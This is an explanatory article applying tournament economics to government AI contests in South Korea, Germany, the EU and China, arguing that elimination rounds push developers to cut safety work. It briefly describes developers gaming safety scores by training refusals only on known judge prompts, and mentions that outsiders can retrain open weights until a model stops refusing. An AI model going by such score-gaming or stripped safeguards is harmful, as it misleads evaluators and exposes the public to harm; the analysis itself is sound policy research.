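# State-funded elimination tournaments and safety effort among AI developers

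## What is a state-funded elimination tournament, and what counts as safety effort?

A state-funded elimination tournament is a contest in which a government supports several teams, compares their work at set dates, and withdraws support from the lowest-ranked teams. A few governments now fund artificial intelligence this way, mainly foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. South Korea has run the leading example since 2025, and Germany began a similar contest in July 2026.

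A team in a state-funded elimination tournament has to show a strong model by a fixed date or lose its funding. Work that makes the model safer takes computers, engineers and time that the team also needs to make the model stronger, so teams may cut safety work first.

### How the tournament differs from a grant, a prize and a consortium

In economics, a rank-order tournament is a contest that pays teams according to their rank rather than the absolute quality of their work. A team that improves its model by 10% gains nothing if all its rivals improve theirs by more. An elimination tournament ranks teams over several rounds, and the lowest-ranked teams lose their place and their support after each one. The cut-off is the score or rank a team needs to stay in.

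Under a grant, the funder reads proposals, picks one or several and pays for an agreed period. Applicants may compete hard for the award, but the winners don't lose the money if a rival does well. In a prize contest, the sponsor sets a goal in advance and rewards the first team to reach it. Teams usually cover their own costs until then, and a team that is far behind can continue for as long as its backers are willing to pay. In a consortium, organisations build one model together and share its funding and results, so they don't compete with each other.

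Actual programmes mix these forms. South Korea chose five consortia as entrants, each led by one company. The members of each consortium cooperated with one another and competed against the other four groups.

### What the state gives, and why it chooses this form

Public support usually includes computing power, because few young companies can pay for the thousands of processors that a large model needs. South Korea's science ministry put in around 200 billion won ($136 million) for processors, datasets and research staff, The Korea Times reported in *Gov’t to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*. Governments also give companies a public title, which costs little. A company that the state has named as one of its few national AI developers can cite that title to investors and customers.

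A dropped team loses the later instalments and the title, and its share may go to its rivals. In Korea, the government moves the losers' resources to the remaining teams, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A dropped team keeps its model and whatever it has learned, but it has to find new money just after a public defeat.

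A tournament appeals to a government mainly because it lets the government compare teams before committing large sums. A first round of funded work is much better evidence that a team can train a large model than a written proposal is. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2022) applied this reasoning in its call for AI projects that year, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*. Where the two best proposals for a task had similar scores but clearly different technical approaches, the ministry could fund both, evaluate them after a first stage and only then decide how to support them further. To get this information, the state must fund parallel work, some of which will stop when teams drop out.

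### Which public AI contests really eliminate entrants?

Many programmes call themselves challenges or races, and most of them select only once.

Germany's Next Frontier AI is an elimination tournament organised by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* sets out three stages over 24 months, with a jury review after each. Up to ten teams receive up to €3 million each in the first stage, up to six receive up to €8 million each in the second, and up to three receive up to €15.5 million each in the last. To enter, a team had to present an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as data efficiency or energy use, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026). The ten teams started work in July 2026, and the contest ends in autumn 2028. Because six is only the maximum for the second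 stage, the jury can pass fewer teams, so a team can fail because the jury finds its work too weak, not only because six others did better.

A lot of money can also depend on one review. Survival value is what passing a round is worth to a team, including its chances in all later rounds. Suppose that SPRIND fills every place, pays the full amounts and has ten equally strong teams. A team that passes the first review then collects €8 million and has an even chance of another €15.5 million. Its survival value is €15.75 million in SPRIND's money alone, more than five times what it received for the first stage. This excludes the largest possible reward, the up to €1 billion that SPRIND intends to help each of the three winners raise. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* points out that this sum is not in the contest's budget and that the winners would have to raise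 it from outside investors. SPRIND also plans a sister contest for robotics, with up to 15 teams and four stages over 36 months, according to Next Frontier, the initiative's website.

The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge has a similar name, but it is in substance a competitive grant to a consortium. The European Commission's call of 13 February, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), offered a single project up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's public supercomputers for one year to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters. On 19 June, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced the selection of EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn. The only competition was between proposals, before anyone had trained the model, and the Commission has described no later round in which EUROPA could lose its place to a rival.

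The European Commission's *AI-BOOST and EUCAIM launch generative AI challenge* describes a smaller EU contest, on medical images of cancer, that comes closer to a tournament. Five teams receive €28,500 each, work for five months and then compete for a final prize of €100,000. They are ranked only once, at the end, and no team loses its funding partway through.

China is harder to classify because "horse-racing" (赛马制), the term officials use when the state funds several teams for the same task, has no settled meaning. Guo, Yan and Huo (2024), of the science ministry's evaluation centre, wrote in *“赛马制”科技项目全生命周期评估体系研究* that the content, scope and evaluation methods of horse-racing were still unclear. The current example in AI is small. In its first open call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the office of China's national AI programme listed six tasks and assigned only one to horse-racing.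 Three projects will each spend two years developing a tool that detects and repairs scientific errors in the output of AI models. The office published no rule on whether or when it would drop one of the three.

In the closest Chinese match, an older call from 2022, the Ministry of Science and Technology planned to fund up to eight foundation-model projects for one year and then continue with only the best. The teams had to take the same tests on a platform the ministry designated, and the results were to weigh heavily in the choice. This amounts to elimination by ranking, though the ministry did not set in advance how many teams would survive.

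Horse-racing is easy to confuse with another Chinese method, "unveiling the list and assuming control" (揭榜挂帅). The research firm China Policy explains in *Unveiling the list and assuming control* that the authorities publish a list of problems and let teams compete to solve them, with few formal limits on who may try. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) applied this method to AI in *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*. The ministry picks a shortlist, the shortlisted teams work for up to two years, and an outside body tests the results so that the ministry can name the winners. The scheme continued in 2026, when Guangdong's industry department (2026) collected applications in six fields, including AI, until 21 August. The 2025 terms contain no provision for eliminating teams during the work. They leave much of the support to the provinces, which the ministry asks to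 help shortlisted teams as well as winners.

South Korea and Germany have each published a schedule of successive cuts, and China planned one such cut for foundation models in 2022. The other programmes select at the start or at the end.

### The parts of safety effort

Safety effort is the compute, staff and time that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its model. It is different from how safe the model turns out to be, because a weak model may need little effort and a very capable one may still be dangerous when released after a great deal of it. Judges mostly see the results of this effort, and how much they see depends on the kind of work.

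| Part of safety effort | The work | What a judge can see | What a judge will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Testers try to get the model to help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack, to find out what it can do | The team's report, and the model's answers if the judge repeats the tests | Tests that the team never ran, and how hard the testers tried |
| Safeguard training | Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests and build filters around it | Refusals on the judge's own prompts | Behaviour on prompts that nobody tried |
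| Security of model weights | Staff protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft | Written policies and certificates | Daily practice, and break-ins that the team itself has not noticed |
| Documentation | The team records its training data, test results and known limits | The whole text | Errors and omissions |
| Delay of release | The team holds a model back until it has dealt with a known problem | The release date | Problems that the team found and left alone |

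Documentation is the easiest of these to show, and security is among the hardest. A team that mainly wants to look careful would therefore write good reports and train its models to refuse obviously harmful requests before hiring people to protect its servers.

Even safety work that judges can see may lower a team's score. Kan and colleagues complain that the safeguards on leading American models, though well-intentioned, often stop honest users from completing harmless tasks. If part of the score comes from users who try the model, each mistaken refusal counts against the team, and the score omits the harm that correct refusals prevent.

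Delay also fits awkwardly into a tournament. An ordinary developer can release a model a month late, but a contestant with a fixed evaluation date has to submit something, and if it holds back its newest model it competes with an older one. Organisers can move the date for everyone. The Korean ministry once moved it from December to January because of trouble with the processors, The Korea Times reported.

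Contest terms also change which parts of safety effort matter most. The Korean project requires teams to publish all technical components, and the European Commission expects EUROPA to make its model openly available. Once anyone can download the weights, guarding them against theft no longer helps. Outsiders can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it. Most of the protection therefore has to come before release, from capability tests and a willingness to delay release if the results are bad.

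### Three different failures

People who say a contest makes developers careless may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A team's safety spending can be too low in two senses. It can be less than the team would have spent under a grant of the same size, or too little given the harm that its model could do to people outside the team, who have no say in its budget. A developer with secure funding can also spend too little in the second sense. Low safety spending among contestants is therefore a reason for concern about their models, but it does not show that the contest caused the problem.

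A team can also break a rule or norm without making its model more dangerous, for example by training on the test questions or reporting a result it did not get. The Korean government disqualified Naver Cloud's team because its model used image and sound components from the Chinese company Alibaba, which concerned the model's origin rather than its safety. Conversely, a team can neglect safety without breaking any contest rule. SPRIND's jury looks for the greatest "breakthrough innovation potential", and SPRIND's public description of the challenge lists no safety requirement. Under that description, a team that ran no dangerous-capability tests could still advance, although the law might separately require some of this work.

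The remaining failure is that a team works on its score instead of on safety, which can happen only where safety counts towards the score. For example, the team might collect prompts that judges have used before and train its model to refuse them, while the model still gives harmful answers to slightly different wording. The team would record the money it spent on this as safety spending, and it may have broken no rule.

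The Chinese horse-racing task could run into this problem because reliability is the product. The programme office requires each tool to catch at least 90% of fabricated citations and to lower the average rate of false output by at least 15%, with no loss of general ability. It also asks the projects to build the benchmark for such errors, covering at least ten specialist fields. Unless someone else supplies fresh test cases, a team could reach 90% by choosing fabricated citations that its tool already recognises, which would leave the scientists who rely on the tool no better protected.

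## How does ranking teams against each other change their spending on safety?

Ranking gives a team a reason to work harder on whatever the judges score and to take resources from everything else. Lazear and Rosen (1981) made the first half of this argument about company pay in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. Lazear and Rosen explained the president's salary as a prize that makes people work harder while they are still in junior posts.

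### Two contestants, effort and luck

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers compete for prizes that the employer fixes in advance, W₁ for the winner and W₂ for the loser. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and each unit of effort costs the worker more than the one before. The worker with the higher output wins, however small the margin.

A worker wins if their lead in effort is larger than the other's advantage in luck. The chance of winning, P, therefore rises with effort, and each worker chooses the effort that maximises

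P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂ − cost of effort.

One more unit of effort brings in the prize gap, W₁ − W₂, times the increase in P. The worker keeps adding effort until this gain only just covers the cost of the last unit. Two identical workers make the same choice, so neither has a lead in effort, and the condition becomes

marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Here g is the probability density of the difference in the two workers' luck. Its value at zero, g(0), measures how often luck leaves them so close that a little more effort would decide the result.

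This condition depends only on the gap between the prizes, not their size. An employer who raises both prizes equally may attract more entrants but gets no more effort from them. Similarly, a government that gives every team the same extra money regardless of rank does not strengthen the incentive to beat the others. For a team at a cut-off, the gap between the prizes is the survival value.

More luck weakens the incentive because it makes close results rarer. Clemson University's lecture notes *Rank Order Tournaments*, which correct a misprint in the original article, give g(0) = 1/(2σ√π) when each worker's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a prize gap of 40 and a σ of 10 points, one more point of output is worth about 1.13 to the worker. With a σ of 20, it is worth half as much.

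However, variance is not always a reliable measure of luck. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compared two luck distributions and found that the one with lower variance produced less effort when four or more players competed for a single prize. They proved that greater dispersion in luck is sure to reduce effort, whatever the prizes and number of players, only if no two percentiles of the distribution move closer together. They also note that in a very large contest the return to effort depends on the density of luck at the cut-off. In such a contest, if luck follows a bell curve, teams have a stronger incentive when the organiser drops half of them than when it drops only a few.

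Lazear and Rosen concluded that tournaments can be efficient because competition for workers forces companies to choose the prize gap at which the marginal cost of effort equals the value of the extra output. A state-funded AI contest lacks the conditions behind this result. No competing employer forces the government to narrow a gap that is too wide, and the score may leave out part of what the government values.

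### When part of the work earns no points

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks and not others. One example was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this happens when both kinds of teaching draw on the same limited attention. If the reward for test preparation rises, teachers give up more by spending an hour on anything else, even if the reward for teaching children to think stays the same.

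They concluded that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the work it can measure. Applied to AI, this is an argument for a grant instead of a tournament when judges cannot see safety work. The argument depends on people doing a certain amount of work without a bonus and dividing it as the employer asks. A government that gives grants would be relying on developers to do the same.

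Franckx, D'Amato and Brose (2004), in *Multitask Rank Order Tournaments*, put several tasks into Lazear and Rosen's contest. The judge measures each task, multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up, and the higher total wins. The condition for effort now holds separately for each task:

marginal cost of effort on a task = (W₁ − W₂) × weight of that task × g(0).

If a task has a weight of zero, the contest doesn't reward it, however large the prize. An organiser who sets the gap and all the weights correctly can get the right effort on every task, provided the contestants don't mind risk.

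Franckx and colleagues mention firms that profit from production and lose money by cutting pollution. Under their formula, the organiser should reward pollution control and give production a negative weight, because the firms already have a reason to produce too much. If AI developers likewise earn money from stronger models and little from safer ones, ranking them by capability strengthens an incentive that is already too strong.

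### An illustration with 100 units of compute

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real team. A team has 100 units of compute and splits them between capability, c, and safety, s. It maximises

A√c + B√s,

where A and B are what the team gains from results in each. The square roots stand for diminishing returns: four times the compute gives twice the result. The last unit on capability brings in A/(2√c) and the last unit on safety B/(2√s). At the best split these are equal, so s/c = (B/A)².

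If there is no contest and the market rewards both kinds of result equally (A = B = 4), the team spends 50 units on safety.

Now the team enters a tournament in which survival is worth 40 and each point of score adds 0.05 to its chance of surviving. *The nature of tournaments* (Akerlof and Holden, 2010) shows that if luck is equally likely to take any value in a range σ points wide, one more point lowers the chance of coming last by 1/σ, whatever the number of contestants. A figure of 0.05 therefore implies a range of 20 points, so luck can add or subtract up to 10.

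Each point is worth 40 × 0.05 = 2 to the team. If capability earns 4 points per √c, the contest adds 8 to the market reward of 4, so A = 12. Safety earns no points, so B stays at 4. The ratio s/c falls from 1 to 1/9, and the team spends 10 units on safety.

| Situation | A | B | Compute for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market alone | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| Contest scores capability only | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Same contest, luck spread over twice the range | 8 | 4 | 20 |
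| Safety earns 0.5 points per √s | 12 | 5 | 14.8 |
| Safety earns 4 points per √s | 12 | 12 | 50 |

Awarding a few points for safety makes little difference. If safety earns 0.5 points per √s, an eighth of what capability earns, the team restores fewer than 5 of the 40 units it had cut from safety. It returns to an even split only when safety earns as much as capability.

These points must also reflect real safety work, which judges often cannot observe well. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, concluded that an employer should spend more on assessing a task the more its workers are tempted to neglect it, and in this example that task is safety.

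The even split at the start assumes a high level of safety spending. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading developer working at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If a team divided 55 units between capability and safety research in the same ten-to-one ratio before the contest, tripling A would reduce its safety compute from 5 units to 0.6.

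The result also depends on diminishing returns, which mean that a team gives up a lot of reward if it abandons safety completely. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) studies contestants ranked on a weighted sum of skills. Returns to effort are constant in that study, so contestants have a reason to put all their effort into a single skill. If returns were constant in the compute example, teams would spend nothing on safety whenever capability was rewarded more than safety.

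A team far from the cut-off has less reason to move compute. Suppose the organiser drops the lowest-ranked of five teams, and one team is 10 points ahead of four equal rivals. Another point adds only about 0.003 to the leader's chance of survival, A is 4.5, and the leader spends 44 units on safety. Two teams under the same rules may therefore spend quite different amounts on safety.

### The teams' odds when everyone shifts

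In the same contest with five equal teams that all start with an even split between capability and safety, each team has an 80% chance of surviving. If one team alone moves to 90 units for capability and 10 for safety, its score rises by 9.7 points and its chance of surviving rises to 99%. That higher chance is worth 7.7 to the team, more than the 6.0 it loses in the market because the new split is less profitable.

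The other four teams can make the same calculation. Once all five have moved away from the even split, their scores are equal again and each has the same 80% chance of surviving as before, but each has lost 6.0 in market value. All five would be better off if they all went back to the even split. A team that went back alone, however, would recover 6.0 and lose the equivalent of 19, because its chance of surviving would fall to 32%.

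Gan describes a similar trap in a model of developers competing for commercial leadership. If all of them reach an advanced system later, each has the same chance of winning the prize, but each can raise its own chance by speeding up. In his illustrative calibration, three competing developers complete the critical period of development in 18 months, whereas under a common rule they would take 69. The model fixes the share of compute used for safety, so competition reduces the time available for safety research rather than its share of compute. Part of the difference between 18 and 69 months also comes from harm that developers impose on one another, which the 100-unit example leaves out.

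The shift raises each team's capability result, √c, by about a third, which may be what the government wanted, but it cuts the team's safety result, √s, by more than half. Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on who would suffer from the missing safety work.

### How a ranking differs from a fixed pass mark

Much of the loss in the example comes from the choice of what to score. Lazear and Rosen noted that a worker who has to beat a fixed standard can have the same incentives as one who has to beat a rival. If every team that reached a set capability score kept its funding, and each point added the same 0.05 to its chance of doing so, A would still be 12 and safety would still get 10 units.

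Under a fixed pass mark, five teams that all become more capable can all improve their chances, and each can return to other work once it is safely above the mark. In a ranking, the score a team needs rises with its rivals' scores, so the team cannot stop when its model is good enough.

Ranking also removes the effect of luck that all teams share. If the judges choose an unexpectedly hard test, every score falls and good teams may miss a pass mark, but the order of the teams does not change. Akerlof and Holden note that this makes tournaments most attractive when shared luck is large. However, reducing luck also raises the return to each point, which gives teams a stronger incentive to spend on capability at the expense of safety.

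A ranking that includes safety could encourage each team to do more safety work but keep the results to itself. A team that publishes a better safeguard raises its rivals' scores and so lowers its own chance of surviving, whereas under a pass mark it would lose nothing by publishing. *Multiple prizes for multiple tasks* (Tang and Xu, 2024) analyses tournaments with this kind of spillover, where effort on one of two tasks affects competitors' performance.

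### When the budget does not bind

The team in the example has exactly 100 units. If it could buy more at a constant price, a larger reward for capability would not reduce the number it used for safety. If the price were one at which the team would have bought 100 units without the contest, then with A at 12 it would buy 450 units for capability and still buy 50 for safety, because it would keep buying units for each purpose until the next one was worth less than its price.

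This requires someone to sell the team 400 extra units before the evaluation date without raising the price. Even leading companies have trouble buying extra compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Young companies that depend on a government for their processors probably face a tighter limit. Staff may be less interchangeable than compute, since a specialist in server security cannot simply start training models, but a team can still choose whom to hire next.

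A developer can also free up compute for safety by serving customers less instead of cutting capability research, and much of Gan's paper on compute allocation compares these two sources. In that model a regulator decides how a developer divides its compute and can order it to serve customers less, whereas a team in a contest decides for itself. If serving customers is a third use in the example, with the same market reward of 4, the team starts with 33 units for each use. After the contest begins, it puts 82 into capability and 9 into each of the others. Safety compute falls by almost three quarters, even though some of the compute moved to capability comes from serving customers.

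A tournament may also enlarge the budget. If public support raised the team's compute from 100 to 500 units, it would spend 50 on safety, the same as before it entered, so comparing the team before and after would show no cut. But a grant of the same size would have left it with 250 units for safety. Comparing the tournament with the grant isolates the effect of ranking.

### Safety work that also improves the model

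*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race towards artificial general intelligence, notes that people often regard safety and capability investments as substitutes. They call the computing power and time that safety takes an "alignment tax". The tax is smaller or absent when safety work also makes a model better at its job. For instance, training that stops a model from inventing facts makes it safer to rely on and more likely to answer test questions correctly.

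In the example, if safety work also adds 2 points of capability per √s, B rises to 8 and safety compute rises to 31 units. If it adds 4 points, the loss disappears. That condition is hard to meet, because safety work would have to raise the score as much as work aimed directly at the score.

Safety spending can also fall when safeguards lead to mistaken refusals. If these refusals lower the team's score by 1 point per √s, B falls to 2 and the team spends fewer than 3 units on safety.

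A capability ranking will therefore affect some parts of safety effort more than others. It may leave work on reliability almost unchanged. Protecting the model weights from theft and testing for dangerous capabilities add nothing to the score, and delaying a release probably lowers it, so a team under pressure has most reason to cut these. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that rewarding the task an employer can measure does harm when it competes with another task, but does less damage or even helps when the two tasks help each other.

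### When customers or the law reward safety

The value of B need not be low. Customers may pay more for a safer model, a court may make a developer pay for harm, and engineers may care about safety for its own sake. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) describes people with mixed motives, who value the real goal but also need to rank high enough on an imperfect measure of it to survive.

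Suppose these rewards together raise B from 4 to 12. The team would then spend 90 units on safety without the contest and 50 with it. The contest still displaces 40 units, but this is less than half of the team's safety effort instead of four fifths. The contest displaces a smaller share as B rises.

How much customers contribute to safety depends on who pays for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, for example, loses its reputation, so it will invest in safety itself or pay the supplier for a safer model. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The supplier may invest too little because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of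 the benefit. Making the supplier liable for accidents gives similar results.

Teams in national AI contests are mostly in the supplier's position, and some have less to gain than Tsoy's supplier. A team that has to publish its model, as in Korea, cannot easily charge for extra safety in a model that anyone can download, though it may still earn money by running it for clients. Tsoy's analysis also covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. Businesses have good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a power grid.

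## What does repeated elimination add to a single ranking?

Repeated elimination raises the stakes of each ranking because a team that survives also keeps its chances in all later rounds. *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Rosen, 1985) works out how this affects effort. Rosen had in mind tennis championships and careers in large companies, where people compete for one promotion partly because it makes them eligible for the next.

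### What it is worth to pass a round

In Rosen's model, players meet in pairs. The winner goes on to the next match, and the loser leaves with a prize that is larger the later they leave. If P is the chance of winning, the value of playing a match is

P × value of playing the next match + (1 − P) × prize for leaving now − cost of effort.

Players work harder the more the value of reaching the next match exceeds the prize for losing this one. That value includes the chance of playing the match after it, so Rosen starts with the final and works backwards.

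AI contests usually rank all the remaining teams together and keep several. *The Optimal Multi-Stage Contest* (Fu and Lu, 2006) studies this format and also finds that effort in a round rises with the expected value of the later rounds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five equally strong teams compete and the government drops one after each of three rounds. Passing the first or second round brings support worth 40. The two teams that pass the third round each get a final place worth 200. Working backwards, the survival values are:

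- Round three: 200
- Round two: 40 + 2/3 × 200 = 173.3
- Round one: 40 + 3/4 × 173.3 = 170

Only 40 of the 170 is support the team receives for passing round one. The other 130 comes from its chances in later rounds.

In the 100-unit example, survival was worth 40, and a team that was scored only on capability put 10 units of compute into safety. If survival is worth 170 instead, A rises from 12 to 38 and the team puts about 1 unit into safety.

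The survival values above leave out the cost of competing in later rounds, which Rosen subtracts. In the 100-unit example, this cost is the market reward a team gives up by neglecting safety. If the market pays once per round, the team gives up 12 or 13 in each further round. Subtracting this cost lowers the value of passing round one to about 148, and the team then spends 1.4 units on safety, which is still very little.

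A single cut from five teams to two would create about the same pressure, because a place would again be worth 200. But the teams would face it only once, and the two survivors could then return to an even split between capability and safety. With three cuts, the teams stay close to 1 unit for the whole contest.

### The size of the last prize

Rosen's main result concerns the final. No match follows it, so the finalists compete only for the difference between the first and second prizes. If every win adds the same amount of prize money, players therefore try hardest in the early rounds and ease off towards the end.

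Rosen simulated a small tournament with two strong and two weak players. When a win in the final added as much prize money as a win in the semifinal, the strong player's effort fell from 120 in the semifinal to 74 in the final. When a win in the final added three times as much, effort rose from 117 to 133.

The invented contest behaves in the same way if a final place is worth only 40, like the other instalments:

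| Round | Survival value if a final place is worth 200 | Compute for safety | Survival value if a final place is worth 40 | Compute for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (five teams to four) | 170 | 1.1 | 90 | 3.2 |
| Two (four to three) | 173.3 | 1.1 | 66.7 | 5.1 |
| Three (three to two) | 200 | 0.8 | 40 | 10 |

With the smaller final prize, safety compute recovers from about 3 units to 10 as the contest goes on. A government that wants teams to compete hard until the end will make the last prize large, which prevents this recovery and also makes surviving each earlier round more valuable.

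Surviving a round is worth less to a weaker team. Passing round one is worth 110 to a team that expects a 50% chance of passing each later round, and 238 to a team that expects a 90% chance. In Rosen's model, stronger players therefore try harder than their weaker opponents in matches before the final, and they win more often than they would on talent alone.

Rosen's basic model also assumes that effort in one round has no effect on the next. In AI, much of the work carries over, because a team can reuse its training data, code and often the model itself. Rosen calls this momentum. Even a team that is sure to pass round one therefore has a reason to keep building capability for round two.

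### Close to the cut-off and far from it

In the single ranking, a lead of 10 points protected most of a team's safety work. Under repeated elimination, a team needs a much larger lead to protect the same share. Suppose a team's score follows a bell curve around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Another point adds 6.6 percentage points to the team's chance of surviving if it expects to land exactly on the cut-off, but only 0.9 if it expects to finish 12 points above.

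With survival worth 170, the team on the cut-off spends less than 1 unit on safety, and the team 12 points above it spends about 13. A team 24 points above the cut-off would stay close to an even split.

An organiser who wants effort has a reason to set the cut-off where it affects the most teams. *Tournaments with Reserve Performance*, by Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, studies tournaments in which a contestant must also meet a minimum standard to win a prize. If luck follows a bell curve, the best standard for the organiser is the most common level of performance.

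A team far below the cut-off also gains little from one more point. Ordinary extra work will not save it from elimination, so it has less reason to take compute from safety for such work. But it can improve its odds of surviving by taking risks.

### Why a trailing team gambles

Suppose a team expects to score 66 and needs 70 to advance. If its score has a standard deviation of 2 points, its chance of reaching 70 is about 2%. A riskier plan with the same expected score and a standard deviation of 6 raises that chance to 25%. Even if the riskier plan lowers the expected score to 64, the chance is still 16%. A bad result does the team little harm, because it would probably have been eliminated anyway.

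A leading team has the opposite incentive. If it expects 74 points, the same increase in the standard deviation lowers its chance of surviving from 98% to 75%.

Rosen noted in a footnote that a weak player might choose a riskier strategy against a strong one, but did not model this. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) examined the question in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*. They concluded that contestants in a weak position, including those with poor results in earlier rounds, should make their performance as variable as possible, while those in a strong position should make theirs as consistent as possible.

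*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a rule for a team of average strength: taking more risk raises its chance of surviving when fewer than half of the contestants survive, and lowers it when more than half do. A team that takes an enormous risk finishes near the top or near the bottom with roughly equal probability, so it survives about half the time. That is better than an average team's usual 40% chance when two of five survive, but worse than its 80% chance when four of five do.

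By this rule, dropping one team at a time encourages less gambling than a single cut from five to two, because keeping four of five, three of four and two of three all favour caution for an average team. In Germany's contest, the jury can keep up to six of ten teams and then up to three of six. If it fills every place, caution has a slight advantage in the first cut and neither strategy has an advantage in the second.

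Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, concludes that a penalty for coming last can remove the incentive to take wasteful risks that arises when only the winner gets a prize. Dropping the lowest-ranked team is such a penalty. However, each new round leaves some team in last place with little to lose, so gradual elimination reduces wasteful risk-taking among average teams without removing it among the weakest.

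Risk-taking also makes the ranking less informative. Fang and Noe (2018) showed in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that contestants take more risks when competition is stiffer, which weakens the link between ability and selection. A less demanding cut can therefore select more able contestants.

### When a safety shortcut is a gamble

These results are about the variability of a team's score, which is separate from the danger its model poses to other people. If a team moves engineers from server security to training, its score will probably rise. The public bears more risk, but the team has not taken a risk with its score, and a leading team may find the move as attractive as a trailing team does.

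A shortcut is a gamble when it could either raise a team's score in the contest a lot or ruin it. For example, a team might try a new training method in the last week and skip the checks that would show whether the model has become unreliable. A trailing team has more reason to take this gamble than a leading one.

The chance of getting caught can also turn a shortcut into a gamble. Suppose that a shortcut adds 6 points to a team's expected score, but the judges detect it half the time and drop any team they catch. The cut-off is 70 and each team's score has a standard deviation of 2:

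| Expected score before the shortcut | Chance of surviving without it | Chance of surviving with it |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2% | 42% |
| 76 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trailing team gains from the shortcut and the leader loses. If elimination is the only penalty, catching 1% of shortcuts is enough to deter the leader, but the judges would have to catch more than 97% to deter the trailing team, because a team that already expects to be eliminated has little to lose.

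### Fixed evaluation dates

Extra compute cannot always speed up safety work. Testers may need several weeks to explore what a new model can do, and engineers then need more time to fix what the testers find. When the evaluation date is fixed, this work uses up limited preparation time, even for a team with plenty of processors.

Suppose a team expects to score exactly at the cut-off, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Two weeks before the evaluation, it finds that its newest model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. It can submit that model anyway, or submit an older version that should score 4 points less. The older version lowers its chance of surviving from 50% to 25%. If survival were worth only the next instalment of 40, submitting the older version would cost the team about 10. Including later rounds raises the value of survival to 170 and the cost to about 42. If the team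 submitted even a day late, it would lose its place unless the organiser accepted late entries.

Successive cuts also make long projects less secure. In the hypothetical contest, a team has an 80% chance of still being in after one round, 60% after two and 40% after three. If it starts a safety project that needs public support through all three rounds, it will probably lose that support before the project is finished. Long capability projects face the same problem, but teams can often show partial results from them at the next evaluation.

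In a tournament with a fixed submission date, a team that finishes training a week early gains nothing by submitting early, so it can use the week for safety tests. In a race to be first, that week of testing would give rivals another week to win. Even with a fixed date, the team will use the week for testing only if another week of capability work would add little to its score.

### How many teams should remain?

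In much of the theory, tournaments work better with few contestants. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a tournament in which researchers compete to find the most valuable innovation for a sponsor. Each researcher tries less hard as the number of contestants grows, so the sponsor should limit entry.

Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that a sponsor can obtain a given amount of research at the lowest cost by admitting two contestants, provided that the cost of the last firm admitted, compared with the average, does not fall as the field grows. Under their formula, if all firms are equally efficient, each extra contestant adds its fixed cost of taking part without changing the total amount of research.

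The best design also depends on whether the sponsor wants the most total effort or the highest single effort. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) showed that one large contest produces at least as much total effort as any two-stage contest, as long as each extra unit of effort costs a contestant the same as the last. For the highest single effort, a final between two contestants is best if the original field is large enough. In very large fields, such a final raises the highest effort to about a third above that in one contest open to everyone. Moldovanu and Sela also noted that many American defence competitions involved only two firms, such as General Electric and Pratt & Whitney for the engines of the F-15 and F-16 fighters.

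In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for a shortlist of two when the organiser selects contestants by ability and publishes the cut-off score. The best performance is again a third higher than without a shortlist, and total performance is the same for a shortlist of any size.

Unlike Moldovanu and Sela, Fu and Lu found that the organiser gets the most total effort by removing one contestant at a time and giving the whole prize to a single winner. For five contestants, their formula implies total effort worth 87% of the prize in this format, compared with 80% in a single round. The results differ because Fu and Lu's model includes luck, with greater effort improving the odds as extra tickets do in a lottery. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, the contestant who makes the greatest effort always wins.

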